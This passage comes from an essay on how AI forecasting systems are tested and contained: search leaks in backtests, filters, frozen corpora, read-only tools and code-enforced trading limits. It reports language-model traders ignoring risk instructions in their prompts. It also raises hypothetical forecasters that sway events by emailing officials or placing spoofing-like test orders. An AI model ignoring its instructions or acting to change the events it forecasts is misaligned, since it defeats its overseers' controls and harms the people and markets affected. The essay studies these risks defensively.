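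One of Murphy's blocks protects the outside world by accident. A question often links to the page that will settle it, and in a backtest that page may already show the answer. The scaffold therefore returns an error when the model requests such a page, so the model can't load the page or otherwise affect it. On a live question, the page doesn't contain the answer yet, so a developer has no reason to keep the block. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring Metaculus tournament, opens these pages.

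### How much later information gets through

Date-filtered search is the most common safeguard in backtests, and it works badly. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) audited it using 393 resolved Metaculus questions. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries per question. The researchers ran them on Google with a filter meant to return only pages from before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. They repeated this on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions. Another model run rated each page from 0 (nothing useful from after the cutoff) to 4 (reveals the answer).

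Google returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that revealed the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. Two people checked 134 of the model's ratings and agreed with 76% of them. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

Many leaks have ordinary causes. Google returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017, but its publisher had kept adding launches through 2023. A 2016 article had a sidebar of related stories that included one about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, it shows that none had begun by 2024.

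The order of search results can also reveal later events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that search engines rank old pages using information from after they were published. They searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of before the pandemic. Removing individual pages with later content wouldn't fix this, because every page in the results may be old.

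Leaks can make a forecaster look far better than it is. El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which at least one page found through Google revealed the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. The average effect across all questions would be smaller, since the researchers chose questions with a known leak.

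Developers who check their results more closely report much lower rates. In BLF, a second model reads each search result and drops any that seems to contain later information. Murphy had a third model audit 2,272 of these decisions. The filter had caught 320 of 341 leaks but had also dropped 577 clean results. Of the 1,375 results it kept, 21 (1.5%) were leaks. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the AIA Forecaster's search results leaked. Removing every forecast that their judge model had flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

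These low rates are shares of results, whereas the 71% is a share of questions. If each result independently had a 1.5% chance of leaking, a question with 50 results would have a 53% chance of at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the true figure lower.

The leak rate also depends on which model searches. Alur and colleagues tried OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in their system, and it appeared to beat every other model they had tested. They then found that 17% of its news queries had leaked, which affected 57% of the questions.

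### Scores with and without a filter

Chai and colleagues measured the effect of removing the leaks with a stricter filter. They gave a separate language model the question, the cutoff date and the correct answer. This model read every search snippet and page before the forecaster did, and removed anything that was dated after the cutoff or gave away the answer.

Five models answered 61 past questions, three times with the filter on and three times with it off. They scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 without the filter and between 23 and 35 with it, and each model lost at least 25 points. One question asked for the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026, which was $249.41. GPT-5.4 gave that exact figure in all three runs without the filter, and gave reasonable forecasts of $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40 with it.

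Most of the drop probably comes from removing leaks, but some comes from removing good evidence. In samples of 150 searches and 150 page visits, the filter missed 2 of 26 leaks in the searches and none of 41 in the pages. It also blocked 14 safe pages, about a quarter of the pages it blocked. One was a *Variety* article that predicted the Oscar nominations two days before the announcement. The filter blocked it because it named a film that was later nominated. A filter that is given the answer may remove correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and so leave the forecaster with misleading evidence.

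Chai and colleagues also compared filtered scores with scores on live questions and found a correlation of 0.92 across 11 runs. That is encouraging for the filter as a testing tool, although the runs came from only five methods.

### The request has already gone out

All these filters act on a page after the server has sent it. By then, the search company has received the query and the site has logged the visit. BLF's filter discarded 39% of the results in Murphy's audit, but this did not reduce the number of searches.

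A filter can even increase traffic to websites. When Chai and colleagues' filter blocked the *Variety* article, the forecaster ran more searches and gathered similar evidence from other film sites. They consider this acceptable because a wrongly blocked page only leads to extra searching, while a missed leak ruins the test. But the extra searching is the problem for someone worried about the effect on websites. Their full system already averaged 47 rounds of tool calls per question on a set of Polymarket questions.

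Most of the filtering also stops when the questions are live, which is the only time research can change the event. Chai and colleagues' filter needs the correct answer, so it can't run on an open question. They entered the same forecasting system in FutureX, a weekly contest on future events, where it didn't need the filter. The AIA Forecaster also answered 250 live questions a night for a week in August 2025. It still had no access to market prices, but there was no later news to keep out. On the 64 markets that closed within days, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which gives developers a reason to keep search on.

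### Frozen corpora

Goel and colleagues' FutureSim is the only one of the five that keeps research from reaching outside websites. Its agents forecast 330 events from the first three months of 2026. They could search and read articles published up to the simulated day, run commands and write files, but they worked in a sandbox that blocked web search, page fetching and every outside connection except the one to the company that runs the model. None of the tool calls, which ranged from 500 to more than 4,000 per run, reached a newspaper's website.

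The articles came from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects copies of web pages for anyone to use. Its crawler had to visit the news sites, but every later test can reuse the copies. Goel and colleagues chose this approach after they tried date filters on commercial search services, including Brave, and found that information from after the cutoff date got through. Murphy considers Brave's filter quite reliable, but added a second filter.

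Goel and colleagues' claim that a forecasting task ensures agents can't change their environment is true of their replay, but not of live questions.

A frozen corpus leaves out sources that a forecaster could find on the live web. Chai and colleagues object that such a corpus no longer resembles the web that a deployed forecaster would use. In the council example, the stored news might include the regional paper but not the council's agenda. Nobody has measured the resulting loss of accuracy by running the same forecaster on both a frozen corpus and the live web.

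It also makes the forecaster's information less current. A live forecaster could use a corpus that adds new articles every night, and a delay of a few hours would hardly matter on most questions, though it would matter more near the deadline. In TimeSeek, Lee and colleagues measured skill as 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. Averaged over their ten models, search improved this measure by 0.06 just after a market opened and by 1.19 just before it closed. The second figure exaggerates the difference, because a market is usually more accurate by then and the measure divides by its small error. TimeSeek also relied on date filtering, so leaks may account for part of the gain.

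### Why "read-only" is weaker than it sounds

Developers often call a tool read-only if it can fetch information but can't post, send or buy anything. Similarly, RFC 9110, the 2022 web standard that defines how browsers and servers communicate, calls a request "safe" if the sender isn't asking for any change on the server. GET, the ordinary request for a page, is safe in this sense.

The definition concerns what the sender asks for. RFC 9110 says that a server may do other things in response, and that the sender isn't accountable for them. In one of its examples, a server logs every request until the log fills the disk and the server fails. In another, someone who clicks on an advertisement asks only for a page, but the click may also cost the advertiser money.

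Suppose the town's website has a poll about the stadium in which each choice is a link. RFC 9110 requires the site's owner to prevent an ordinary page request from casting a vote, but a careless developer may not have done so. In that case, a forecaster that opens every link to read the page behind it would vote both for and against the stadium.

Even a read-only tool sends information in its requests. If the forecaster types "stadium vote invalid public notice" into the search box on the town's website, the site may record the phrase. A clerk who looks through the week's searches might then open the file, as she would after an email, and the effect on the vote could be the same.

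A read-only tool prevents deliberate messages and orders as long as websites follow the standard, but loading a page can still have effects, such as inflating its view count.

### Separating the forecaster from the trading account

A system that trades can still keep its language model away from the orders. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, describe Raven-Agent, which trades on Polymarket with real money. One module estimates the probability that each contract will pay. Ordinary code then decides what to buy, and the model can't override it. The code ranks contracts by their expected return per month, keeps the best four and sets each stake at

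¼ × (p − q) / (1 − q) × W,

where p is the forecast, q is the price and W is the money available. It then checks the order against fixed limits, such as a cap on any single trade and a cap on all bets related to one event.

Limits written into code seem to hold better than instructions. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment called Prediction Arena, in which six language models traded directly on Kalshi for 57 days with $10,000 each. All six lost money, and they often ignored advice about risk in their prompts, but the limits in the code held. By the same reasoning, a forecaster without an email tool is safer than one whose prompt tells it not to write to officials.

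Separating forecasting from trading stops the model from placing an order just to see how other traders respond. Raven-Agent's code buys only when the forecast is above the price, so the model would have to misstate its forecast to get a test order through.

The orders can still move prices despite the split. Suppose Raven-Agent has $1,000 and forecasts a 60% chance of postponement while the stadium contract costs 50 cents. The formula gives a stake of $50. In the earlier market with b = 100, that order would raise the price to 70 cents, well above the forecast. Raven-Agent also limits its stakes to the liquidity available, which would probably shrink the order. But its fixed limits protect the trader's money and don't directly cap the change in price. One version of its forecasting module also uses market prices, so a later forecast could partly reflect Raven-Agent's own trades.

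The table compares the five kinds of restriction. A pipeline can combine several, as FutureSim does by blocking network access and limiting the forecaster to a frozen corpus.

| Restriction | Stops later information coming in? | Stops queries going out? | Stops messages and orders? | Cost in freshness or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date-filtered search | Partly. Major leaks on 71–81% of audited questions | No | No | May lose useful pages that have a wrong date |
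| Filtered page fetching | Mostly. Missed none of 41 leaks in one sample | No | No | About a quarter of blocked pages were safe in that sample |
| Frozen corpus | Yes, if the dates are right | Yes, except to the company that runs the model | Only if the network is closed as well | Misses whatever nobody has stored yet |
| Read-only tools | No | No | Yes, if websites follow the standard | No replies from people and no test orders |
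| Forecaster split from the trading program | No | No | Stops the model's own orders, but the program still trades | None shown. Returns improved in a replay of 59 decisions |

### Contest and exchange rules

Some rules apply regardless of what the software allows. Metaculus requires the bots in its tournaments to forecast without a human in the loop, which makes the contest a fair test of AI. It also requires them to post a comment explaining each forecast. These comments give readers a partial record of the research, though they may leave out most of the queries. Neither rule limits whom a bot may contact.

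Exchanges restrict people who can influence an outcome, but only if they trade. Kalshi's rulebook bars insiders from trading on events they can influence, and Polymarket adopted a similar ban in 2026. The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, requires exchanges to list only contracts that aren't readily susceptible to manipulation. In February 2026 its enforcement staff drew attention to two Kalshi disciplinary cases, one involving a political candidate who had traded on their own candidacy. The regulator's finding against Santos rested on similar concerns.

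These rules clearly cover a councillor who bets on the stadium vote, but it is much less clear that they cover an outsider whose honest question leads the clerk to find a mistake. The regulator's main rule against manipulation prohibits intentional or reckless deception. It could therefore apply to a trader who circulates a fake screenshot, as someone did in the dispute over Fabian's report, but not to one who sends a truthful email. The trading rules don't cover emails from a forecaster that doesn't trade.

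On regulated exchanges, US law bans spoofing, which includes placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone accepts it. If a forecaster offered to buy 20 contracts to see how other traders react, and planned from the start to withdraw the offer, the order could count as spoofing even though its purpose was research.

### Measures aimed at outgoing effects

Developers already use some measures that would reduce the effects of research, usually for other reasons. One is caching, which means keeping a copy of a page to avoid requesting it again. BLF saves its search results as files that the model can consult later in the run. Sharing copies among all five runs on a question would reduce requests further. In the earlier page-view example, the chance of a "yes" would be 18.4% with one shared load, compared with 30.9% with five separate loads. But the copy may go out of date,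 for instance if the clerk posts a notice an hour after the forecaster saves the page.

Researchers also use query logs to look for leaks. Murphy reread BLF's saved search results and page lookups, and Alur and colleagues used a judge to examine 4,411 search responses. The same logs could show which small websites a forecaster visits most, or whether it keeps returning to the page that will settle a question. They would be even more useful if the forecaster identified itself to the sites it visits, because a site's owner could then match the forecaster's logs with the site's own.

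Some pipelines also limit the number of searches, and these limits could probably be tighter. BLF stops after ten steps. Lee and colleagues propose giving forecasters a search budget, because search made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date they tested. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on questions where it ran four to seven searches, and worse where it ran 13 or more. It may have searched more on harder questions, though, so a lower limit could still make forecasts worse.

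Some requests are already pooled. When many bots buy their news from AskNews, it can collect an article once and pass it to all of them. A tournament organiser could do the same for other pages by fetching each one once for all 274 bots, and could spread the requests over the day so that a small server doesn't receive them together. This is only a proposal, and the delay would matter most in the last hours before a deadline. Another proposal is to limit price impact. A trading program could refuse any order that would move a price by more than half a point, which would limit a purchase in the stadium market to about two shares.

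Some general-purpose agents, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, ask the user for approval before sending an email. The five forecasting systems have no email tool, so human approval of their messages is still only a proposal. An approver could point the forecaster to the published agenda instead of the clerk, or remove a leading detail from the question. To allow this, Metaculus would have to make an exception to its rule against human involvement, because someone who decides which questions a bot may ask also influences its forecast.

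The organiser could avoid that difficulty by writing to the clerk once, on behalf of every bot, and publishing the reply. The clerk would get one email instead of 274, and no bot would gain an advantage by asking. But even one email may prompt her to open the file.
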